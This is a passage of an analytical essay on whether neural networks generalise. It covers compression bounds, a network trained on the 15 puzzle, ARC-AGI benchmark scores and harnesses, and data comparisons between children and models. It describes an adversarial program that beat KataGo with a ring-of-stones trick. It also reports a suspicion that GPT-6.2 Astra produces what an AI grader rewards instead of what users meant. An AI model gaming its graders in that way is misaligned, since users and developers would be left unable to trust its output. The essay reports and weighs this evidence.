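Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) disputed the first conclusion in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*. He compressed the activity in a network's last hidden layer into the few numbers needed to reconstruct it, and found that better models needed fewer of them. In this compressed space, most test cases did lie inside the hull. Whether a network interpolates or extrapolates can therefore depend on which numbers are used to describe a case. But he and Balestriero agree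 on the more important point, because he also found that being inside the hull did not seem to be what mattered.

Marcus's even-number experiment helps to show what critics can still claim. In binary, each number is a corner of a hypercube with one dimension per digit, and no corner lies inside the hull of the others. So the unseen even numbers that his networks got right were outside the hull of the training examples, as were the odd numbers they got wrong. The difference was that the last digit had never varied in training. A critic can drop the word "extrapolate" and claim that networks fail when a new case differs from the training examples in a respect that never varied among them, or that always varied together with something else, like the colour of the cubes. The results on hulls don't count against this claim, because Balestriero and colleagues used ordinary test images, which come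 from much the same distribution as the training images.

The critic must say in advance in what respect new cases have to resemble the training data, and raw similarity is a poor guide to this. Photographs of two different faces turned to the same angle may have few pixels in common, but a network that learns to estimate the angle can learn to represent them in nearly the same way. Wilson cites work in which such a network predicted a rotation of 60 degrees after training only on distant angles. He thinks this ability to learn which cases are alike is much of what distinguishes neural networks from older methods, though he adds that other methods can do it too. So whether a new case is "close" to the training data in the sense of premise 2 depends partly on what the network has learned.

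### Why networks with more parameters than examples generalise

Standard theory long gave good reason to expect very large networks to fail even on new cases from the training distribution. Sterkenburg and colleagues explain why with the example of a shopper predicting from colour and softness whether a mango will taste good. If the shopper may only draw a straight line between good and bad mangoes on a chart, and the line separates fifty of them correctly, it will probably classify the next one correctly too. But a boundary that can take any shape can loop around each good mango individually, so a perfect fit is no evidence that it will get the next one right. The theory guarantees a small generalisation gap only when the available rules have limited capacity, or ability to fit arbitrary answers. Textbooks therefore warned against models that fit their training data perfectly.

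Neural networks often fit their training data perfectly and still do well on new cases. One natural explanation was that networks had modest capacity in practice, because training could reach only a small part of what they could express. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, such as frogs and ships. They trained each network once with the true labels and once with every label replaced by a random one, so a frog might be labelled a ship and there was no rule to learn. Their smaller version of Inception, an image network, had about 1.65 million parameters, or 33 for each of the 50,000 training images. The plain network in the table has slightly more parameters.

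| Network | Training labels | Correct in training | Correct on new images |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Small Inception | true | 100% | 85.75% |
| Small Inception | random | 100% | 9.78% |
| Plain three-layer network | true | 100% | 52.39% |
| Plain three-layer network | random | 100% | 10.48% |

With ten classes, guessing gives about 10 per cent. The networks had memorised 50,000 meaningless labels, which took only a little longer than learning the real ones. So their capacity was large in practice too, and limited capacity could not explain why they did well with true labels. Regularisation, which covers the techniques developers add to discourage overfitting, could not explain it either. The figures in the table are for training without regularisation, and turning on two common forms raised Inception's score only to 89.05 per cent.

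Networks can memorise and still learn real patterns. When Zhang and colleagues randomised some of the labels, accuracy on new images fell steadily as the share of random labels rose. The network fitted the false labels and still learned whatever pattern remained in the true ones. The plain network fitted the true labels as perfectly as Inception did, but got barely half of the new images right. Since the two networks were also similar in size, the difference in accuracy must come from which of the many perfectly fitting solutions each one reached. Image networks such as Inception reuse the same parameters across different parts of a picture, which suits objects that can appear anywhere in it.

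A very small model illustrates how training can settle on one solution among many. Suppose it predicts a number by computing $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, and its single training example has $x_1=1$, $x_2=1$ and the answer 2. Any two parameters that add up to 2 fit perfectly, including (1, 1) and (101, −99). Gradient descent that starts from (0, 0) ends at (1, 1), because the two inputs are equal and so every step changes both parameters by the same amount. For slightly different inputs of 1.1 and 0.9, the parameters (1, 1) predict 2, while (101, −99) predict 22. In linear models like this one, gradient descent from zero reaches the smallest parameters that fit the data, even though the training objective doesn't explicitly favour small parameters.

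This also helps to explain double descent, which Mikhail Belkin and colleagues made famous in 2019. As they enlarged their models, the error on new cases first fell, then rose until the models were just large enough to fit all the training data, and then fell again, sometimes below its earlier minimum. A model that is just large enough can fit the data in very few ways, all of which may be erratic, whereas a much larger model can fit it in many ways, and training tends to find a less erratic one. As Wilson points out, physicists and computer scientists had described the same curve about thirty years earlier, and even simple linear models produce it.

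Wilson's general explanation is that a learner should be able to represent almost anything but should lean towards simple solutions. His illustration is a curve built from powers of $x$ up to the 150th, trained to minimise

$$\text{misfit to the data}+\sum_j \gamma^{\,j}w_j^2,\qquad \gamma>1.$$

Here $w_j$ is the parameter that multiplies $x^j$, and the penalty for using a power grows with the power. If the data lie on a straight line, the curve will be close to a straight line, because the high powers would add a large penalty without improving the fit. If the data are pure noise, the curve will use the high powers to fit the noise. The model can memorise anything and still generalises when there is a simple pattern, like the networks in the random-label experiment.

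An old theorem gives this idea some precision. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\text{error on new cases}\;\le\;\text{training error}+\sqrt{\frac{K\ln 2+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples and $K$ is roughly the number of bits in the shortest description of the trained model. Suppose a network makes no errors on 50,000 images and someone can compress it to 3,000 bits. Then, with 95 per cent confidence, it will get at most 14.4 per cent of new images wrong. A network that has memorised 50,000 random labels from ten classes needs about 166,000 bits, and the formula then allows an error above 100 per cent, which is no guarantee at all. Wilson cites a real bound of 16.6 per cent for a CIFAR-10 network with millions of parameters. The number of parameters does not appear in the formula, so a huge network can count as simple if it compresses well.

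Sterkenburg and colleagues think such appeals to simplicity are incomplete. A rule with a short description in one language can have a long one in another. Older theory proves that the generalisation gap is small when the class of available rules is small, but they know of no theorem that connects an individual model's simplicity with good generalisation. I think the bound above is less of a counterexample than it appears.

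The bound holds for any code fixed in advance, including one that gives its shortest descriptions to bizarre rules. It works because only a few models can have short descriptions, so a good fit by one of them is unlikely to be luck. Ordinary simplicity helps in practice because of the properties of photographs and networks, and no theorem guarantees that it will.

It is still an open question why larger networks should lean more strongly towards simple solutions. One suggestion is that, as a network grows, the parameter settings that generalise make up a larger share of all the settings that fit the training data. Wilson supports this with an experiment in which researchers drew parameters at random until a network fit its training data. That network generalised about as well as one trained in the usual way.

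Large language models often have far fewer parameters than training tokens. Olmo 3 had more than 170 tokens of pretraining text for each parameter, so it could not have memorised all that text. A bias towards simplicity still matters for such models, because many different rules can predict the same text almost equally well. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-3 gave much higher probability to number sequences that a short formula could generate, and that larger versions of the model did so more strongly. Even untrained language models with random parameters showed some of this bias.

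### Why theory does not settle premise 2

Some mathematical results seem to rule out general learners. By one no-free-lunch theorem, every learner gets the same average score on unseen cases if all possible problems are weighted equally. For yes-or-no questions, that score is 50 per cent. This is because for every problem in which the answer to an unseen case is yes, there is another that matches it on all the training cases but in which the answer is no, so any guess is right in one and wrong in the other.

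The theorem applies to people as much as to networks, so it can't show that networks generalise worse. It also depends on giving problems with no pattern the same weight as any others. Of all long strings of zeros and ones, at most about one in 500,000 can be shortened by even 20 bits, but real data can usually be compressed a great deal. Goldblum and colleagues turned tables of data on subjects such as airline delays into images and gave them to networks designed for photographs. The networks generalised well enough to yield meaningful bounds on their error, even though the tables had no spatial structure. Evidently, quite different kinds of real data share something that one learner can exploit.

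The theorem does show that learning requires assumptions, and a critic can argue that the ones built into networks are wrong for some problems. Rezaee notes that researchers working on proteins, tables and chemistry each tried to represent their data as text, found it inadequate and added components that handled the data's structure directly. This is a reason to doubt that one design suits every problem, but only experiments can show which problems need such components.

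The more encouraging results apply only to further draws from the training distribution. The bound limits the average error over those draws. If one kind of case makes up one in three million of them, a model could get every such case wrong and its error rate would rise by only about 0.00003 percentage points. If that kind of case then becomes common in use, the bound no longer applies. A preference for simplicity does not remove the difficulty either, because the rule that Marcus's networks learned in place of the identity function is about as short as the identity function. Premise 2 could therefore be true even of networks that generalise very well within their training distribution.

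### A network that learned the 15 puzzle

*How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities* (Bhatia, 2026) gives an unusually clear example. The 15 puzzle is a four-by-four tray with fifteen numbered tiles and one gap. The player slides tiles into the gap until the numbers are in order. Bhatia wrote each game as a sentence in a language with 17 tokens, one for each tile, one for the gap and a full stop. The first 16 tokens describe the starting board, each later token names the tile that moves, and the full stop means the puzzle is solved.

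He generated a million random boards and had a conventional program, the teacher, solve them all. He then trained a small language model from scratch to predict the next token in the resulting sentences. It never saw ordinary text or a statement of the rules. Before training, most of its moves were physically impossible. After training, he tested it on 3,000 boards it had not seen. It reproduced the teacher's exact solution on 2,996, solved two others by a different route and failed on the remaining two. Memorised answers could not explain this, because the puzzle has 10,461,394,944,000 possible arrangements and the training boards made up about 0.00001 per cent of them.

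Bhatia then gave the model a board that was one move from completion. It made a few moves and then tried to slide a tile that could not move. He also gave it a solved board, where the correct response was a full stop. It again made a few moves before attempting an illegal one. It gave its first mistaken moves probabilities above 97 per cent.

The model had trained on random boards, which are nearly always well scrambled. Most need at least 30 moves, and only about one in three million can be solved in 20 or fewer, so a million random boards will most likely include none that easy. The model was close to perfect at the levels of difficulty common in its training, but its accuracy collapsed on easier boards. Bhatia points out that human learners fail on the hard boards instead.

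Every training sentence ended with the last tile sliding into place, so in one sense the model had plenty of practice with nearly solved boards. But that final move came after a long series of other moves, and almost never straight after the 16 tokens that described the starting board. A nearly solved starting board was therefore far from anything in the training data, even though it would look familiar to a person. Someone using the ordinary method on Jaap's Puzzle Page, which fills the top row from left to right without disturbing the tiles already in place, would find nearly all the work done. The model had learned something that matched the teacher on scrambled boards but not on others, much as Marcus's networks matched the identity function only on even numbers.

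The two failures among 3,000 random boards were lapses in reliability, whereas the failure on the solved board was a failure under distribution shift. An ordinary test would almost never reveal the second kind, because random test boards, like the training boards, would include almost no easy ones. More random boards would hardly help, since even ten million would include only about three that could be solved in 20 moves or fewer. Deliberately adding a few thousand easy boards would probably help much more. A defender of scaling can call this a simple fix. Critics reply that somebody first has to notice what is missing, which is easy with a child's puzzle and much harder with the whole range of human work.

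## How well current models handle new tasks

Bhatia's puzzle network was small and trained only on sliding-tile puzzles. Critics have found similar failures in far more capable systems, including a Go program that no human can beat in ordinary play. But failures from 2022 or 2025 are weak evidence about the models of late 2026. The best of these models score close to 100 per cent on a test designed to expose such failures. How much their scores count against premise 2 depends on what the test measures and how the models' developers prepared for it.

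### Go, kiwis and the Tower of Hanoi

In Go, two players place stones on a board and capture each other's groups by surrounding them. KataGo, one of the strongest programs, learned mainly from millions of games against itself. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), by Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues, describes a second program trained only to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. This program won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it played Go badly by ordinary standards. It got KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounded the ring. KataGo treated the ring as safe until it was too late. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games against a bot running KataGo, without a computer's help.

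Such rings seldom arise when two strong players meet, so KataGo had little practice with them. Its developers later added such positions to its training. Tom Tseng and colleagues tested that defence and two others in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024). All three gave some protection against known attacks, but new attackers soon beat them. The new attackers won 91 per cent of games against the version trained on the extra positions, 81 per cent against one trained through several rounds of attack and defence, and 78 per cent against one built on a different kind of network. Most of the new attacks were further variants of the ring.

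These results fit premise 2 well, since extra training fixed the cases it covered but not similar ones. The comparison with people is less clear, because nobody can play millions of games against a frozen copy of a human champion to look for blind spots, and champions may have some. But a champion who had lost to the same trick three times would start to work out what was going wrong, which a program with fixed parameters cannot do. KataGo was also trained only on Go, so we can infer little from its weakness about whether broad training would help.

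*GSM-Symbolic* (2024), a paper by Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, tested how language models handle small changes to school word problems. The researchers took 100 problems from a popular test and generated 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. Some small models' scores fell by several percentage points, while GPT-4o's fell by less than one. Adding an irrelevant remark lowered scores more. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The answer is 190, but some models subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Such remarks lowered the worst-affected model's score by about 65 percentage points and that of o1-preview, an early reasoning model, by 17.5.

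The models' mistake is partly excusable, because school problems seldom contain useless facts and a pupil might also wonder what the small kiwis were for. Still, a system that understood the question would not subtract them. The models of 2026 are far better at mathematics. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model, released in September, scored 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems. Such a model is very unlikely to fail a shopping problem because the numbers have changed. But research problems are precisely worded and do not test whether an irrelevant remark can mislead it, so the kiwi result is old but not clearly refuted.

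Apple's other well-known paper, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, June 2025), tested reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, on puzzles that can be made gradually harder. In one of these, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With $n$ discs, the shortest solution takes $2^n-1$ moves. The models solved small versions, but their accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain size. Near that size they also wrote less working, although they had room for more. Giving them the solution procedure hardly helped.

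Critics soon found faults in the design. Alex Lawsen pointed out that the researchers had marked models down for failing to solve a river-crossing puzzle that has no solution with six or more pairs of people and a boat for three. He also objected that long solutions take a lot of text. The Tower of Hanoi with ten discs needs 1,023 moves, so a model that could apply the rule but made an error once every thousand moves on average would still fail most of the time.

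*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, repeated two of the Apple researchers' tests. When given only solvable river-crossing puzzles, the models managed more than 100 pairs. But they still went wrong on the Tower of Hanoi at around eight discs, even when they could work through it in stages. Apple's researchers therefore exaggerated the collapse, but they found a real weakness in the models of 2025.

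### Puzzles that nobody should be able to prepare for

Chollet's grid puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, date from 2019. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes how the puzzles are meant to stop solvers from relying on memory. People wrote each puzzle by hand around a different rule. The solver typically sees three worked examples and gets two attempts. The puzzles need no language or facts, only ideas that children usually have before the age of four, such as what counts as an object. Official scores come from puzzles that the organisers have not published. Two people who tried the original private set scored 97 and 98 per cent.

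In the first contest on these puzzles, in 2020, the best of 913 teams solved about 20 per cent with a program that searched through combinations of hand-written operations. Language models grew enormously over the next few years but did not do much better. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, which now runs the tests, reports that the latest models still do poorly on the puzzles if they rely on pretraining alone.

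Scores rose when systems began doing more computation during the test. The best contest entry of 2024 reached 53.5 per cent by briefly fine-tuning its network on the examples in each new puzzle. That December, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored about 76 per cent within the contest's cost limit. So premise 2 described pretrained networks fairly well when they had to answer at once, but much less well when they could adapt or reason first.

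ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, with puzzles that combine several rules or apply them in sequence. People needed about 300 seconds for each, compared with 30 for the older puzzles. The organisers tested the puzzles on more than 400 untrained people and kept those that at least two had solved. This standard did not require most people to solve a puzzle, and the average person scored 60 per cent, as the forum post *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* notes. At the end of 2025, the best commercial model was Claude Opus 4.5, at 37.6 per cent, according to ARC Prize. By July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had reached 92.5 per cent.

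Part of the rise probably came from training on similar puzzles. A developer can have a model invent and solve millions of them, check the answers with a program and train the model on the reasoning that led to correct answers. Chollet and Knoop's team think that something like this has happened. They tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on grids of digits, with a prompt that didn't mention ARC or colours, yet its reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours that ARC uses. The model must have seen a good deal of ARC material, but the team could not tell whether this exposure was deliberate or how many points it added.

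Another complaint is that the early failures had more to do with perception than with reasoning. A language model usually receives a grid as a string of digits, row after row, so in a grid 30 cells wide, a cell and the one directly below it are about 30 places apart. The model has to count places to find symmetry that a person sees at a glance. In *ARC Is a Vision Problem!* (2025), Keya Hu and colleagues treated each puzzle as a task of turning one image into another. They trained a standard image network, with no language component, from scratch on ARC data alone, then briefly on the examples in each new puzzle. It scored 60.4 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, close to the average human score.

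An even smaller system, with a network of 76,000 parameters, won a prize in the 2025 contest. For each puzzle, the network starts from random values and trains for about 20 minutes on that puzzle alone. It solves 20 per cent of the public evaluation set for ARC-AGI-1. Both results suggest that ARC-AGI-1 was a less pure test of general intelligence than its reputation implied, since a narrow system with suitable assumptions about pictures can solve many of its puzzles.

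### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with short games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has a handful of possible actions, such as pressing a key or clicking on a cell, but is not told the rules or the goal. The first level is an easy introduction, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. To keep the games distinct, the designers considered two games too similar if a single program could solve both and was no more than half the combined length of two separate programs.

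The foundation tested 486 members of the public in San Francisco, in 90-minute sessions. Ten people tried each game, and a game qualified only if at least two of them finished every level on their first encounter. The foundation's claim that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games refers to this threshold and doesn't mean that a typical person solves them all. OpenAI estimates from the published records that the average tester would score 48 per cent on the 25 public games.

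A score depends on the number of actions as well as on success. If the middle-ranked person among those who finished a level needed $h$ actions and the machine needs $a$, the machine scores

$$S=\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2,$$

with a limit on the credit for beating the human figure. Twice as many actions earn 25 per cent, and ten times as many earn 1 per cent. Thinking costs nothing. Later levels carry more weight, so in a game with five levels the introductory one is worth only a fifteenth of the total.

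Claude Opus 4.6 led at the launch with 0.5 per cent. A model could earn that score by matching a person on the first level of four of the 55 test games and achieving nothing else. Some people thought the scoring was rigged. eWeek's *Every AI Model Fails This New Intelligence Test* quotes a critic who said the squared penalty was there to produce low scores. The penalty does widen the gap between clumsy and neat solutions, but it can't explain scores this close to zero, which come from levels the models never finished. The foundation had also softened the rules by April. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes the original rules, which compared machines with the second-best of the ten people. Under those rules, Opus 4.6 had scored 0.25 per cent.

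The scores then rose faster than on either of the earlier tests.

| Date | System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2020 | best contest entry | about 20% | – | – |
| 2024 | best contest entry | 53.5% | – | – |
| 2025 | best contest entry | – | 24% | – |
| End of 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | – | 37.6% | – |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | – | – | 0.5% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
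| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 98.5% | 95.0% | 62.7% or 99.9% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 98.5% | 95.8% | 70.3% or 100% |

The last two rows give two scores for ARC-AGI-3 because the foundation ran each model with two harnesses. A harness is the program that connects a model to a test. It shows the model the current state of the game, passes the model's action to the game, and controls how much of the earlier turns the model can see.

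OpenAI had complained about the official harness in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so GPT-5.6 Sol could see its past moves and the short notes it had written with them, but not the thinking behind them. The harness also dropped the oldest turns once the record passed 175,000 characters, which left room for about forty grids at most, since each grid has 4,096 cells. OpenAI then ran the public games with two of its ordinary settings, one that keeps the reasoning and one that summarises old material when space runs out. The score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model wrote a sixth as much text.

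Chollet largely accepted the complaint. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he ruled out harnesses containing knowledge about the test but allowed general settings available to every customer, if testers report the settings and the cost. When Astra appeared, the foundation used two harnesses. The Standard harness treats all companies' models alike and carries forward only the notes a model saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses the company's own memory features.

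ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the model's scores at six levels of reasoning effort. They ranged from 17.5 to 62.7 per cent on the Standard harness and from 96.7 to 99.9 per cent with the adapter, where the best run also cost less. The adapter gave Astra access to its own earlier reasoning but no information about the games, so it had to work out their rules by playing. A person who forgot every thought after each move, apart from a few notes, would do worse too. The 62.7 per cent score is fairer for comparing companies, and ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should also manage on the Standard harness. But the 99.9 per cent score is better evidence on premise 2, which is about whether a network can cope with something new.

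Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports the harsher view that Astra's record scores rely on heavily optimised prompts. This does not fit ARC-AGI-3 very well, because the official prompt the foundation published in April is five short sentences and tells the model little more than that it is playing a game and should try to win.

In a run with the adapter that scored 98.6 per cent, Astra also needed fewer actions than the median human finisher on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. The foundation had expected people to remain more efficient even after machines could finish the games. It now says that frontier models follow an almost all-or-nothing pattern, in which a model that has understood a game plays it about as efficiently as a person. Astra wrote itself notes in a shorthand it had made up for the game, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2".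 ARC Prize quotes one from the 708th frame of a game, so the best models no longer fail on long sequences of moves as those of 2025 did on the Tower of Hanoi, at least when they can keep notes.

Action counts measure only the experience a player gains during the game. They leave out what the model learned in training and the cost of computing. The best adapter run cost about $340 a game, while the foundation paid its human testers about $13 per attempt. GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect run in November cost about $75 a game.

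### Did the developers train for it?

A commenter on Alberto's July newsletter, *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, predicted that a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 would mean nothing, because developers beat every such test by building large collections of similar games. These games suit reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, since a program can tell when the player has won. OpenAI says that its settings do not specifically target ARC-AGI-3, but that statement is about the harness and does not cover what Astra trained on. Scores also rose suspiciously fast, from 0.4 per cent for GPT-5.5 in the spring to more than 97 per cent for models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic by November.

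In ARC Prize's *Results*, a table that runs to 20 November 2026, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 96.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 81.7 on ARC-AGI-2, but 2.6 on ARC-AGI-3. An October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 94.5, 78.1 and 5.8 on the same tests. One would expect these scores if practice on grid puzzles had taught the models little beyond solving them. The models may also have trouble keeping track of a long game, and the table does not show which harness produced each score.

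But the foundation had prepared for this kind of cheating. It published only 25 games, made the hidden ones harder and deliberately gave them different mechanics. Researchers built harnesses around three of the public games, but the benefit did not carry over reliably to the others. With such a harness, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 per cent on one game and stayed at 0 on another. The first result shows that Opus could read the frames of the game it won, but the foundation goes a little too far in also taking it as proof that visual perception is not what limits models. The foundation's analysis of GPT-5.6 Sol, which Alberto summarises, is better evidence. That model nearly always recognised how a game worked and lost later, when it had to plan.

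If OpenAI did train Astra on thousands of invented games, Astra would have learned how to work out unfamiliar games and applied that skill to games whose rules and goals it had never met. That is generalisation across tasks, although within one family. Critics can reply that all short games on a coloured grid are similar. But in April the foundation described the hidden games as out of distribution relative to the published ones, and expected them to be hard for that reason. By that standard, Astra's result counts against the premise.

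Chollet's position has moved with the evidence. In *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, Chollet (2025) wrote that "large-scale pretraining has plateaued on true generalization". In January 2026 he and his colleagues granted that reasoning models show some real ability to adapt, but said that this ability, unlike human reasoning, depends on how much the model already knows about a field. Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reports that when ARC-AGI-3 came out, he said any rapid improvement in the scores would be real progress towards AGI. OpenAI's position has moved further. Its president, Greg Brockman, said at the launch of Astra that people might look back on it as the model with which AGI arrived.

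The improvement came within six months. In its analysis of Astra, which Chollet reviewed before publication, the foundation calls it "meaningful progress towards generalization" but declines to call it AGI, because the games are small and closed and each has a definite goal. This is consistent with Chollet's December 2024 criterion that AGI will have arrived when it is impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. According to Alberto, the foundation is already working on ARC-AGI-4.

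### Problems that nobody set as a test

Unsolved problems in mathematics are new in a stronger sense, since no training set can contain their solutions. Paul Erdős left hundreds, and one benchmark uses 68 that were still open. GPT-6 Astra was the only model to solve any. It proved one conjecture and found a counterexample to another, each of which took about 15 hours and cost a little over $200. Across all the testers' attempts, Astra solved five of the 68 at least once, using more than $220,000 of computing. It failed on the other 63, most of which it attempted two to five times.

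OpenAI also reports two results about prime numbers. Mathematicians had known for over a decade that infinitely many pairs of primes lie at most 246 apart, and Julia Stadlmann recently lowered this to 240. The company says that Astra helped lower it to 186 and also improved part of a bound on unusually large gaps between primes that nobody had changed for more than 80 years. These are OpenAI's own claims, but it has published the proofs and material for checking them, so outsiders can verify the results without relying on the company's word.

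Astra solved only five of the 68 problems, but people had failed on all 68, so this low rate does not count against it in a comparison with people. As evidence on premise 2, the successes rule out the explanation that the model remembers answers, but not the suggestion by Marcus and his co-authors that models solve such problems by recombining known techniques. Testing that suggestion would mean comparing each proof with the literature and deciding how much recombination still counts as staying close to the training data.

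In mathematics, as in the games, a wrong answer can be recognised as wrong. Marcus (2026) made this point on launch day in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*. He called the model impressive and felt vindicated that it described the games in symbols, as he had long said AI systems should. He thought the key question was whether the ability is robust, and he expected plenty of trouble on open-ended real-world tasks.

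His claim to vindication is only half convincing. He has argued for years that networks need separate machinery for handling symbols, but on the Standard harness Astra's notation was just text that the network produced. In another setup, where it could run code, it wrote its own maze solver and a program to predict guards' movements. If a trained network can write such tools as needed, developers may not have to build them in.

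His forecast about open-ended work has held up better. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026) describes a study in which AI agents had six days and $3,000 to carry out a research project. They read the literature, wrote the code and produced complete papers, but they kept pursuing weak hypotheses and made poor use of reviewers' comments, and the papers were rejected. The individual steps were familiar, but the agents couldn't judge which idea deserved the effort, and no program could supply that judgment by checking an answer.

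Users reported something similar about GPT-6.2 Astra, the model with the perfect score on ARC-AGI-3. Zvi Mowshowitz, who collected reactions in late November, called it very intelligent and very unwise. He wrote that it solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wanted. One user said it had finished a mathematics project that he had spent two months on with another model. But nobody loved it at Every, a company of 30 people that tries new models on its daily work. They found its writing a step backwards and complained that it stopped too early when they asked it to build a whole program. By contrast, OpenAI promised more direct and specific writing in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, and reported record scores on tests of professional work.

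Reactions on social media are a poor sample, and some of these complaints are about taste. Yet OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded in his announcement that the company needed to do more to make its models pleasant to work with. Mowshowitz suspects that Astra has become very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user meant. If he is right, this is a distribution shift much like the one Bhatia's network handled poorly, since the model does well by the standard used in training and less well by a slightly different one.

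### Where premise 2 still holds

Premise 2 is now hard to defend as a general statement about deep networks. The best models of late 2026 can enter a small world they have not seen, discover its rules and reach its goal in fewer moves than most people who reach the goal. A critic could defend the premise only by claiming after the fact that every such world was close to the training data.

Narrower versions of the argument that neural networks generalise poorly still stand. One concerns worst-case performance. ARC scores are averages over games designed without a particular model in mind, and the Go program KataGo also looked unbeatable until an opponent searched for its weaknesses. A comparable search would look for games that people find easy and Astra cannot play. If it found a whole family of such games, as the search in Go found a family of weaknesses, critics could say that Astra's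 ability is broad but has many gaps.

The other version concerns tasks where success is a matter of judgement, such as choosing a research question or guessing what a client wants. The evidence here is one study of research agents and many user reports, which is too little for a firm conclusion. It suggests, as Marcus and Chollet both predicted, that models are strongest where a program can check the result. Much ordinary work can't be checked that way, and neither can many of the things people learn on the job.

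## How much data people and models receive

People often learn things on the job from a few examples and corrections, whereas a language model trains on trillions of tokens. According to premise 3, this need for data is a symptom of poor generalisation. The size of the data gap depends on what one counts. A model gets up to a million times more words than a person, but a twelve-year-old has received about fifteen times more data than the model if one counts signals in the optic nerve.

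### Words

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel assumes that a person hears and sees about 2,000 words an hour. Over 16 waking hours a day for 18 years, that comes to 210 million words, and Patel uses a round 200 million tokens. He compares this with training sets of tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. A model trained on 20 trillion tokens gets 100,000 times as much language as a person, and one trained on 200 trillion gets a million times as much.

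The higher figure is a guess about companies that don't publish the size of their training sets. Of those that do, DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, Alibaba trained Qwen 3 on 36 trillion, and Meta trained Llama 4 Scout on 40 trillion.

Patel's figure for people is probably too high for young children. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) relies on recordings by Jill Gilkerson and colleagues, which suggest that children hear 2 to 7 million words a year, including speech they overhear. At Patel's rate, the total would be nearly 12 million. But the recordings covered children aged 2 to 48 months, who can't read. A teenager who reads for an hour a day at 250 words a minute takes in another 5.5 million words a year.

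The table shows the data gap for each estimate, with the yearly figures extended to age 18 and converted into tokens. The last column assumes a training set larger than any of those above.

| Language received by age 18 | Model trained on 15 trillion tokens | 40 trillion | 100 trillion |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 million words a year (48 million tokens) | 310,000 | 830,000 | 2,100,000 |
| 7 million words a year (168 million tokens) | 89,000 | 240,000 | 600,000 |
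| Patel's estimate (200 million tokens) | 75,000 | 200,000 | 500,000 |

*AI Learning Efficiency*, a critic's web essay, calculates that a four-year-old who heard 100 words a minute for twelve hours a day would have heard about 105 million words. The author, who has a child of that age, calls this estimate ludicrously high and thinks the true number is ten or a hundred times lower. The recordings imply 8 to 28 million words by age four, so a tenth of the estimate is about right, but a hundredth is too low.

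However, these ratios compare how much data people and models receive, not how much they need to reach the same level. A model trained on 40 trillion tokens can write in dozens of languages, program computers and answer exam questions in law and medicine. No person has learned to do all of this, yet the model also makes mistakes that no four-year-old would make. Comparing efficiency would require training a model on as much language as a child receives and testing what it can do.

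### Everything the senses take in

Children do not learn from words alone. In 2024 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, estimated how much a four-year-old has seen. He assumed that the two optic nerves have 2 million fibres between them, that each carries 10 bytes a second, and that the child has been awake for 16,000 hours, or 57.6 million seconds:

$$2\times10^{6}\times 10\times 5.76\times10^{7}\approx 1.15\times10^{15}\ \text{bytes}.$$

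By this estimate, the child has received 1.15 petabytes of data. A training set of 10 trillion tokens, at two bytes per token, takes up 20 terabytes, so the child has received nearly 60 times as much data as the model. Under the same assumptions, a twelve-year-old has received about 170 times as much.

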